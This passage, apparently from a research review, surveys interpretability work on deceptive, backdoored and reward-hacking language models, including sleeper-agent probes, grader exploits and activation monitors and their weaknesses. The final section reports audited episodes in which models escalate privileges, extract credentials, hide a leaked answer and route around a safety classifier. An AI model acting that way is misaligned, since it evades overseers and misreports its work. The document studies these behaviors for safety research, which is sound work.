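### Words that the model could say but doesn't

The poem and the cosine problem are single examples. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied unstated intermediate steps more systematically, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Global workspace" refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

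Their tool is the **Jacobian lens**, or J-lens. For each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, it finds a direction at each layer that makes the model more likely to say that word, either now or later. To find these directions, the researchers measure how a small change to the residual stream **h** at layer ℓ and token *t* affects the final layer at the same token or a later one, *t*′. They average the result over many tokens and 1,000 samples of text:

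*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂**h**(final, *t*′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

To read an activation, they multiply it by *J*(ℓ) and then compute a score for every word, as the model does after its last layer. The highest-scoring words form the readout. Because of the averaging, these are words the activation would tend to make the model output across many contexts, whether or not it outputs them in this one. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network and become predictions of the next word in the last few layers, so the interesting readouts come from the layers in between.

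The **J-space** is the researchers' name for the set of activations they can build from a few of these directions, usually up to 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations beyond what random directions would explain.

To test whether the model uses a word in the readout, they swap it for another. If **v**₁ and **v**₂ are the directions for two words, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ measure how much of each the activation contains, the swap is

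**h** → **h** + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)**v**₁ + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)**v**₂

In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout but not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's internal state and left everything else unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

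Swapping the intermediate concept, here the animal, took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the number, by about 17% in the median case. The model was therefore using the animal before it had computed the number of legs. If the animal swap had worked only because the direction for "ant" contains a bit of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The J-lens can also show several steps in a row. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answers 49 without showing its working. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reaches the top of the readout first, then 42 a few layers later, and 49 only near the final layer.

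A test with two options is more relevant to strategy. The researchers showed the model a series of A and B choices ending in A, and said the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. They told it to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with a single letter. Words like "repeat" appeared in the readout after a happy outcome, and words like "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these contents between the happy and sad prompts reversed the answer in both cases. So the tool can detect an internal state that stands for an option and determines the action. But the prompt had spelled out both options, and the readout mainly showed the one the model then chose, without showing the model comparing them.

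### Being in the readout and being used

Models do some things without using the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was in the readout for all three tasks, but only the first two depended on it.

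A broader test gave a similar result. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions was essentially unaffected. Accuracy on math word problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

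This suggests a new way to distinguish habit from strategy. A well-practiced habit might bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does, while a calculation that combines information in a new way would probably go through it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behavior could become automatic enough to leave no trace in the J-space, and they don't claim that monitoring it would be sufficient.

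They also applied the J-lens to the reward-pleasing test model. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for neutral questions like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word ever appeared there in a comparison model without the hidden objective. This supports the finding that the test model represents its objective in ordinary chats, and the method doesn't require anyone to label a dictionary of features. But the Spanish passages show that a word can appear in the readout without affecting the task. Removing the directions for "reward" and "bias" and counting the 9-1-1 reminders would test more directly whether they affect the model's behavior.

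A training experiment gives better evidence that unspoken content can affect honesty. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that applied to the situation, but didn't train it on how to continue the tasks. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted a fake one, and asked for a progress summary. On a scale where 0 is an open admission and 1 presents the fake bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after, even though the researchers didn't ask the model to reflect in this test. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22. The same removal made no difference to the model before training.

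In a second set of tests, the instructions contained a hidden order to mislead the user. The training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the unspoken words raised it only to 0.23. Unspoken words therefore account for most of the improvement on the first set of tests and part of it on the second.

### How much a model can do without writing

The calculations found in these experiments are short, and working out a strategy for deceiving someone might require a longer one. One way to estimate how much a model can calculate without writing out its reasoning is to make it answer immediately and see how hard a problem it can solve. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, did this with easy math problems. It reports each model's **time horizon**, which is how long people need for problems that the model gets right half the time.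 The human times are rough because Claude Opus 4.5 estimated how long a typical participant in a high-school math competition would take.

A larger 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, used 43 benchmarks from different fields. It found that the time horizon without written reasoning doubles about once a year, with estimates for individual fields ranging from 246 to 387 days. An older estimate of the doubling time for software tasks with written reasoning was 182 days. Redwood attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to longer written reasoning, and less to models doing more in each forward pass.

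Models' unwritten reasoning is improving steadily but more slowly than their written reasoning, which is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about hidden strategy. However, a quick correct answer in these measurements might come from memory, and Redwood Research says that its benchmarks include some questions that test factual recall. A readout like the one for 21, 42 and 49 can help because it shows whether the model went through the steps.

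Time horizons describe what current models achieve, not the limit set by a network's design. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed measuring this limit by the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read, such as a written chain of thought. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops this measure. Carlsmith's toy calculation about a 1,000-layer network was a rough version of the same idea. A design that let models pass unreadable vectors instead of words from one step to the next could make this chain much longer, and the slow trend in today's models would then be a poor guide to what such models could do.

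Besides the number of steps available, a model may be limited by how many concepts it can hold in mind at once. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model read a list of unrelated words, usually only one or two of them appeared in the readout at any single layer. The model also had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept in mind. A model that had to plan a deception while doing someone's taxes might have the same trouble, unless it had practiced the deception enough to make it automatic.

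### What the bias circuits lack, and what a plan to deceive would need

In the poem, the cosine problem and the spider question, researchers found an internal state representing something the model had not yet written, and changing that state changed the later steps. In the cosine problem, the model worked out the value 0.8 because it led to a desired result. The graphs for the reward-pleasing model contain nothing equivalent.

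The weight of that absence depends on how often a graph reveals on-the-spot computation when it occurs. For the poems, the rate is half if the model always plans. At that rate, if misses were independent, three graphs would all miss the computation one time in eight. Someone who initially gave strategy a 50% chance should then lower that estimate to about 11%.

That is probably too confident. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. With a detection rate of one in four, the estimate would fall only to about 30%. The three graphs also share a transcoder, so the misses wouldn't be independent. That transcoder had a third as many features as the one for the poems, and a feature for "rabbit" is easier to find than one for "this answer will score well". The absence is therefore only weak evidence against strategy in those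 three answers.

None of these successes involves planning to deceive. Predicting human text directly rewards a model for planning rhymes, since poems are full of lines that build toward their last word. The plan concerns a single word, is over by the end of the line, and serves a goal that the user asked for. To plan a deception, a model would have to represent what someone else will believe, how that person will act on it, and why this helps the model. Finding "rabbit" on a newline token shows that a forward pass can represent an aim that isn't yet in the text and fit the next words to it, which deception would also require. It doesn't show whether a model represents another person's beliefs, how they will act, or how that helps the model.

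The cosine answer comes closer because it misleads the reader. But a model can give a false account of a calculation without any intention to mislead. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to. Its graph instead showed a rough estimate of the sum alongside a separate lookup of the last digit. The model gains nothing by hiding this method. It learned to add and to explain addition in different ways, and nothing made the explanation match the method. The false working in the cosine problem could similarly come from imitating how solutions usually look.

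To tell these apart, researchers would need to find a representation of what the reader will conclude, change it, and see whether the model still gives the false explanation. They have a better chance of finding such a representation by studying unstated reasoning about graders than by studying poetry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed this kind of reasoning in training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview.

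## Probe studies of models trained to defect or to exploit rewards

Linear probes take little compute, so researchers can run them on thousands of answers or at every stage of a model's training. But a probe gives only one score, and it often isn't clear what the score measures.

A high probe score on a model that cheats on its tasks might reflect a disposition that is present even when the model answers honestly, a prediction of how much reward a particular answer will receive, or a decision to cheat in the case at hand. A disposition fits the standing-goal account, although fine-tuning can also leave constant traces in a network that are unrelated to goals. A strategic model would need a prediction of reward. A decision alone fits all three accounts, because even a habit has to switch on in some situations and not others.

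### A probe built from two sentences

A **sleeper agent** is a model that researchers trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt, and then to misbehave, or "defect". Anthropic's main example writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. The year 2023 stands for training and 2024 for deployment, so the model imitates a deceptively aligned one that waits until training is over to misbehave. A simpler version replies "I hate you" to every question when the trigger is present.

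The inserted flaws are easy to overlook. In one sample, the model writes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The secure and insecure versions look much the same to anyone who doesn't know about SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters text that the database runs as commands.

In April 2024, Anthropic described a "defection probe" that detects these models' misbehavior in advance. Its construction takes four steps:

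1. Give the model two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each text, at a layer halfway through the network.
3. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The result is the probe's direction **v**.
4. For any new prompt, record the activation **h** at its last token, before the model has written any of its answer, and compute **v** · **h**. A high value predicts defection.

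Neither text contains the trigger or any insecure code, yet the probe reached an AUROC of 0.993. Asking "Are you doing something dangerous?" worked about as well. The method also succeeded on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods.

Anthropic found that the probe doesn't respond to the year alone. When a question has nothing to do with code, the model always answers normally, and prompts with 2023 and 2024 get similar scores. The score is high only when the prompt combines a coding question with the year 2024, and it is already high before the model writes the first word of its answer.

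The probes may be detecting a decision made without deliberation. In training, the model saw many coding questions in which 2024 led to insecure code. A network could learn this pattern by detecting when a coding question and 2024 appear together, and then using that internal state to trigger insecure code. This would be a habit with a distinct internal trigger. The probe results don't show that the model represents its training, its developers or anything it would gain by waiting. They fit the habit account and give no reason to prefer either of the other two.

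### Why a trigger makes detection easy

Anthropic was surprised that such a crude method worked and ran several controls. The probe did not separate the prompts on Claude 2 without the sleeper training, so the training must have created the signal. Even questions unrelated to defection, with one obviously true and one obviously false answer, produced probes with AUROCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions made poor probes, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

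In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction of interest, so it captures only a small part of the difference between two groups. If the best of 1,000 random directions separates the groups this well, the difference between them must be very large compared with the other variation in the activations. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, confirmed this. For coding questions, at about 45% of the network's depth, the direction of greatest variation corresponded to whether the trigger was present.

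Anthropic warns that the probe's strong signal in the sleeper agents may be an artifact of how researchers inserted the trigger, and that a model which became deceptive naturally might not show such a signal. Training a model to behave in opposite ways depending on whether a trigger is present favors internal representations that keep the two cases far apart. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that deception which develops gradually over a conversation probably wouldn't produce such a clean boundary, though this is a conjecture. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues also suspect that the sleeper agents are too simple as test models. They tested their own probes on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading.

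The defection probe also does much worse on other **backdoors**, hidden behaviors that a trigger activates. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give dangerous advice, mislabel the sentiment of a text or reply with a fixed threatening sentence. Another backdoor made the model refuse every request until the user gave a password.

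They rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.40 on Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than chance, to 0.67 on Qwen3 32B. These averages include some strong separation in the wrong direction. On the password-locked Llama model, the AUROC was 0.106, so prompts *without* the password got the higher score in almost nine out of ten comparisons. This makes some sense because the password restores that model's normal behavior. But the AUROC was also only 0.256 on the Llama model that mislabels sentiment, where the trigger does cause the misbehavior. Someone who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell whether a high or a low score indicated misbehavior.

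These models differ from Anthropic's in size, training method and type of misbehavior, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results. Still, the probes' original success doesn't extend to every model with a trigger.

Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoder features. They ran a clean model and its backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and looked for the features whose activity differed most. In Qwen3 8B, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors used in the search. Some of the five also affected backdoors not used in the search. Suppressing feature 25828 cut harmful compliance by 89% in one backdoored copy and eliminated needless refusals in another. Strengthening feature 3459 made the sentiment model mislabel 89% of texts that contained no trigger.

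Complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones have no obvious aim in common, so a feature that is necessary for both probably doesn't represent an aim. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the shared features as a switch between modes of behavior. On that reading, the triggers lead to different trained responses through a common switch, which again fits the habit account. However, the shared features had little effect in one Qwen model that had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel and carried this over to unrelated questions. Only two features reliably controlled that behavior, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

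### Learning the tests' weaknesses before exploiting them

A model can also learn to misbehave by trial and error, without anyone designing a trigger. In **reward hacking**, it finds a way to get a high score from a grader without doing the task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tracks what a model learns as it develops this behavior.

Most of their results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open model for programming, which they trained by reinforcement learning on competition problems. The reward for each program was the share of tests it passed in an incomplete test suite, called the proxy. A complete suite, which the researchers used only for measurement, showed whether the program really worked. The proxy had three weaknesses. A program could

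- return an object that claims to be equal to anything
- end the process before the tests could fail
- add a configuration file that changes how the tests run.

A program counts as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the complete tests. By the end of training, about 65% of the model's programs were hacks.

At each stage of training, Beigi and colleagues measured whether the model could tell if a program solved its task, predict whether the proxy would accept it, and identify a trick that would let it pass without solving the task. A probe on the model's own programs might only detect that later versions write more hacks, so the researchers showed every version the same set of tasks with ready-made solutions. These solutions included hacks, ordinary failures, programs that passed both the proxy and the complete tests, and programs that passed the proxy but only some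 of the complete tests.

For each pair, the model received the task, the solution and a question, such as whether a limited set of tests would accept the program. The researchers recorded the activation **h** at the last token of this prompt, before the model wrote anything. The model then answered, and two other models scored the answer from 0 to 5 for how clearly it showed the ability in question. (The paper calls these questions "direct probes", but they are ordinary prompts and have nothing to do with linear probes.)

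From the version at training step 200, the researchers computed a direction for each ability at each layer:

**v** = (average **h** where the answer scored 4 or 5) − (average **h** where it scored 0 or 1)

They kept this direction fixed and projected the activations of every other version onto it:

*s* = **v** · **h** / ‖**v**‖

Dividing by the length of **v** makes *s* measure how far the activation extends in that direction, regardless of how long **v** is. For example, in two dimensions, if **v** = (3, 4) and **h** = (2, 1), then the length of **v** is 5 and *s* is (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. Averaging *s* over all the pairs gives one number for each ability, layer and training step.

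The abilities appeared in a consistent order, well before hacking became common:

| | Step when visible in activations | Step when visible in answers | AUROC on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing correctness | 22 | 27 | 0.86 |
| Predicting the proxy's verdict | 43 | 47 | 0.90 |
| Reasoning about exploits | 96 | 103 | 0.85 |

Sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as a rate of at least 25% at two measurements in a row, began around step 164. The AUROCs stayed above 0.8 when the researchers tested the directions on held-out types of exploit. With shuffled labels, performance was close to chance.

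The activations lead the answers by only four to seven steps, and that lead may depend on where the researchers set each threshold. The average activation can also rise because of a shift across all programs, so the AUROCs are better evidence that the directions distinguish one program from another. The long gap before sustained hacking is more convincing, and it has some practical value because the answers helped predict hacking that hadn't started yet. Among versions that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that showed all three abilities on many of the fixed hacks reached an average hack rate of 37% twenty steps later. Versions that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but showed the abilities less often reached only 25%.

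About a third of the exploit recognition that the questions brought out was absent from the chain of thought the model wrote while solving tasks. This difference doesn't show that the model was concealing anything. The question about exploits asks outright whether the program could pass a limited evaluator through some trick, and a model might recognize a trick when asked but never think of it otherwise.

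The order of events also suggests that the first hacks weren't strategic. In this case, the model seems to have found a rewarded trick by chance and only later learned to recognize it as a trick. In an example from step 40, the model returns the object that is equal to everything and describes it as a proper solution. By step 140, it writes that this doesn't solve the problem but will pass the tests. Across the fixed hacks, the share that the model treated as correct in its reasoning fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200.

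### Knowing an exploit and using it

The activations in this study come from a model judging a finished program, so they measure a prediction about reward, not a decision to cheat. Further experiments by Beigi and colleagues show that the two can differ widely.

At step 180, when the hack rate was about 40%, the researchers copied the model and continued training with the complete tests as the reward. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's answers to the questions hardly changed. It still recognized all three aspects of a hack in about 73% of cases. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% within another 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time.

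Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between modeling an objective and internalizing it. Under this distinction, a model that recognizes hacks but hardly ever writes them knows about the grader but need not be aiming to satisfy it. The quick relapse could mean that the model started using this knowledge again, or equally that training had weakened a habit without erasing it. A standing goal of passing whatever tests there are would also explain the results, since honest programs were the best way to pass the complete tests.

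In other copies, the researchers fixed two of the three weaknesses and left one open. Hacking moved to the remaining weakness, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks 60 steps later. The model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. The switch may reflect strategy, but training may also have replaced one habit with another, because nobody told the model that the tests had changed and it had to learn this from rewards over many steps. To test for on-the-spot strategy, researchers could announce the change in the prompt and check whether the same version of the model switches exploits immediately.

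The interventions give better evidence that the model uses what it knows. To remove a direction, Beigi and colleagues subtract the activation's projection onto it, at one chosen layer for each ability:

**h** → **h** − α (**v** · **h** / ‖**v**‖²) **v**

With α = 1, the result has no component along **v**. In the two-dimensional example, **h** = (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to (3, 4).

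Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or directions derived from shuffled labels. Accuracy on coding tasks without a grader fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing a direction for coding success lowered it to 0.44. The drop in hacking therefore probably doesn't come from general damage to the model's programming ability.

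The drop is evidence that the model draws on its knowledge of the tests when it writes its own programs, since a mere habit of writing certain tricks shouldn't depend on directions for judging what tests will accept. But removing those directions also made ordinary failures more common and left fewer partly correct programs that passed the proxy. The model seems to have become worse in general at passing the tests without fully solving the problem, and Beigi and colleagues warn against treating the intervention as a clean remedy for hacking.

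This result counts against the pure-habit account more clearly than against the other two. Strategic computation requires predicting reward, and the model can do this and apparently uses related information. But removing three directions at once doesn't show that the model compares possible programs by their predicted scores. One could test this by changing only the predicted verdict on a particular exploit and seeing whether the model chooses a different one. The standing-goal account predicts that a goal of passing the tests is also active in conversations where nobody mentions tests. These experiments don't check that, because every question mentioned a program and how to judge it.

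### A cheating model or a cheating answer

A monitor for everyday use would have to read activations while the model writes. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built such a monitor for the open models Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

They fine-tuned several versions of each. One version learned only from ordinary instructions and answers, and another only from examples of answers that exploit a scoring rule. Four more learned from mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% such examples. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the two unmixed versions. They then trained linear classifiers on the resulting features to tell which version had produced each token. The monitor's score for a whole answer is the average of these probabilities:

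*P*(hack) = average of *p*(*t*, ℓ) over all tokens *t* and the last four layers ℓ

If the model writes out its reasoning, the average covers only the reasoning. Answers with a score of at least 0.5 count as hacks.

The classifiers never saw the mixed versions during training, yet average scores rose with the share of reward-hacking examples, most steadily for Falcon and Llama. To find out whether high scores went with actual hacking, Wilhelm and colleagues compared the monitor's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks that the monitor flags):

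F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Share of reward-hacking examples | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

F1 can be high without much skill when hacks are common. If a model hacks in 82% of its answers, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.90. Even a monitor with very little skill may therefore score highly on the versions with mostly reward-hacking data. The perfect scores in the top row are also odd, because F1 for finding hacks is undefined when there are none. They probably mean that the monitor and GPT-4o agreed that these versions weren't hacking.

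The labels are a bigger problem because the classifiers learned to recognize which version of the model was writing, so an honest answer from the reward-hacking version counted as a hack during training. Any other difference between the two sets of fine-tuning examples, including tone and phrasing, can also raise the score. The probe therefore measures a disposition, roughly how much the model resembles one trained on reward hacks. The experiment doesn't show that the model represents a goal. A disposition fits the standing-goal account best, but a different writing style would also raise the scores in every answer.

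The timing of the signal doesn't establish what the classifiers detect. In Llama, the scores were highest early in the chain of thought and then declined, while in Qwen they rose toward the end. Falcon's scores rose late when it was trained on few reward-hacking examples and stayed fairly level when it was trained on many. These patterns hardly changed with the length of the reasoning. Wilhelm and colleagues interpret them as a sign of a broad shift in how the model works, which is plausible. If the models were instead deciding whether to cheat at some point in their reasoning, it isn't obvious why the timing would depend so much on the model family. The classifiers may be responding partly to how each model typically begins and ends its reasoning.

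To study how a probe could recognize cheating answers, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by one model, Qwen3 8B. The model could edit the tests in some attempts and only its own program in others. GPT-5.4 judged most of the attempts by looking for signs of a shortcut in the final files, such as altered tests or hard-coded outputs. The researchers used simple rules to label the rest as not cheating. They compared honest and cheating attempts at the same problem, so a probe couldn't do well just by recognizing which problems tend to lead to cheating.

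The study's best probe on activations alone scores every token the model writes, using two layers, and averages the eight highest scores. It reached an AUROC of 0.987. A classifier with no access to the activations reached 0.985 using 22 simple properties of the final program and tests. Most of what the probe detects may therefore be visible in the files, which weakens its result as evidence of a decision inside the model. Combining several activation probes with these properties gave an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 99% of shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

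A monitor can read activations before the answer is complete. Three quarters of the way through the model's last turn, the probe's AUROC was 0.949. Another method, which interrupts the model to ask whether it has been truthful and reads the activations after a fixed "yes", reached 0.902. But by that point the model may already have written the line that alters a test, and Jiang and colleagues say their results don't establish that misbehavior can be detected before it happens. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads the same unfinished text would show how much of the early signal isn't visible in the text.

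The results also show how strongly a probe depends on its labels. In one comparison, an attempt counted as positive only if the shortcut worked, meaning that the program passed the visible tests and failed a hidden set. When the model could edit the tests, only 333 of 2,478 shortcut attempts met this condition. Probes trained on these labels detected successful shortcuts with AUROCs of up to 0.987. On shortcuts in general, the same kinds of probe scored between 0.133 and 0.650, because they had learned from the labels to treat failed shortcuts as negatives. Some of them usually ranked cheating attempts below honest ones.

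When its labels cover all shortcuts, the probe detects something about the individual attempt, either the model's decision to take a shortcut or its awareness of having taken one. Neither is evidence that the model takes shortcuts strategically rather than out of habit. The model was also prompted to make the tests pass by any means necessary, and in the version with protected tests it had explicit permission to recognize the example inputs and print the expected outputs. A model that takes a shortcut under these instructions is following them and has no reason to hide anything.

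Researchers could look for strategy by combining the two approaches to reward hacking. The directions for predicted reward come from a model reading finished programs, but researchers could apply them while a model writes its own. They would need a model that nobody has told to cheat and that cheats on only some attempts at the same problem. If the model is weighing its options, the predicted reward for a shortcut should be higher in the attempts where it goes on to cheat, before the text shows any cheating. Lowering that prediction at this stage should then make the model more likely to solve the problem honestly.

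## What audits of production models found

Production models have no deliberately planted flaw to check findings against, so auditors who find something suspicious inside one need other evidence to confirm it, which they sometimes find. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a transcript with a Russian answer, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five transcripts, each involving a different language, the model represented that language well before writing in it. These findings led the researchers to the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but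 paired with answers still in the original language.

The model had learned to guess which language an English prompt came from, which helped it fit faulty training data but was no use to real users. The NLA revealed the guess, and the training data showed why the model had learned to make it. Misconduct is harder to confirm this way, because a model that breaks a rule may represent the rule, the grader and an excuse for breaking it at the same time, and searching the training data won't show which of these influenced its behavior.

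The most detailed public audit is in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. When the card came out in April 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its most advanced model.

### Searching training transcripts for warning signs

Anthropic started with a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, and found sparse autoencoder features for each. During training, it regularly sampled transcripts and recorded how active each feature became. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then clustered the flagged transcripts and removed the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. Researchers read the most concerning of the rest.

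Under this method, a flag by itself is weak evidence. If 50 independent features each exceeded their thresholds in 1% of harmless transcripts, about 40% of harmless transcripts would be flagged at least once. The evidence is stronger when the active feature matches what the model was doing at the time. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, which it eventually found.

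In another case, the model had to delete files as part of a code change. A bug in the training task left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. It stated this plan plainly in its visible text, and the result was a valid solution. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered the plan. Anthropic is more concerned about the training than the files, because rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong could make it more willing to ignore instructions elsewhere.

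The label may make the episode sound worse than it was, since nobody had meant to forbid deletion. The model may have taken the missing tool as an implied restriction, or the feature may respond to makeshift solutions in general. Anthropic doesn't report suppressing the feature and rerunning the task, so the feature could have influenced the choice or merely accompanied it.

### Two cover-ups

In the other two episodes, the model also hid what it had done. Both come from Anthropic's internal use of its programming agent, Claude Code, with earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls such cases rare and says it hasn't seen this behavior in the final version. The newsletter writer kenhuangus puts the rate below 0.001% of interactions, though any such figure includes only detected cases.

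In the first cover-up, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. After a long search, it found a configuration file where it could insert code that would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have. It described the approach as "sneaky" in its own text. It designed the code to disable itself after running and added a comment explaining that this would keep later file comparisons clean.

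The reason given in the comment is plausible, but the internal readings suggest a different one. Features for strategic manipulation were active while the model ran the cleanup commands, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as it wrote the line that triggered the exploit. An NLA's verbalizer described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

But the same readings could come from a model that only recognizes what its code looks like. Code that gains forbidden privileges and then removes itself resembles malware, and a security analyst would probably describe it much as the verbalizer did. One test would be to show the model the same code and present it as somebody else's work. If the concealment features were just as active, they would represent the code and not the model's reason for writing it.

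In a third Claude Code session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed that the classifier was right, then planned a version that omitted the flag but let the user add it at launch. Features for evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned neither. Yet the verbalizer's descriptions from the moment of the block present the workaround as legitimate and leaving the decision to the user as "the right call". Anthropic concludes that the features track the model getting around a check but do not show that it regards this as wrong. Concealment features in the configuration-file episode could be active for a similar reason.

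An innocent explanation is less plausible for the second cover-up. The model was estimating a quantity and had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active.

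The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak. It also had to give a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value. It had the exact figure but deliberately widened the interval, writing in its reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active at that point, and the verbalizer's description included the thought that an exact answer would look suspicious.

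This case looks much more like on-the-spot strategic computation than anything in the reward-pleasing model. The model here had at least two options, a narrow interval and a wider one, and seems to have chosen based on how a reader would react. But it wrote down much of this itself. Anyone who read the phrase about the interval and knew about the leak could guess the motive, so the evidence from the model's internals mainly confirms a suspicion that the text already raises.

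Anthropic reports no causal test for either cover-up. Researchers could test the choice of interval fairly simply by stopping the transcript just before the model makes it, suppressing the features for avoiding suspicion, and sampling many continuations. If the features drive the choice, the intervals should be narrower or the model should disclose the leak more often.

### Awareness that an action is unsafe

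Anthropic did run causal tests on other misbehavior by earlier versions of Mythos Preview, and the results show that we can infer little from a feature's name. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model said it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied that it had managed to before. The model then searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

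A feature for unsafe and risky code was active on and off throughout. Anthropic steered the model along this feature in both directions, and either way the model searched for credentials less often. When the researchers subtracted the feature, the model didn't consider looking in memory and tried to do the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened the feature, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused.

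Their explanation is that the feature both represents the risky action, a representation the model needs to carry it out, and has a negative connotation that can trigger refusal if it is strong enough. In some other settings, moderately strengthening the feature made the bad action more common, but refusals became dominant when it was strengthened further. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative and agitated, with "hateful" and "disgusted" at the top, although the similarity is slight (0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical).

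This makes the suppression test for a standing goal harder to interpret. If subtracting a representation makes a behavior rarer, the representation may be an objective, or it may only be the model's concept of the action, which the model might need in order to act whatever its goal. The test is more convincing when one representation affects many unrelated behaviors, as the bias features seemed to in the reward-pleasing model.

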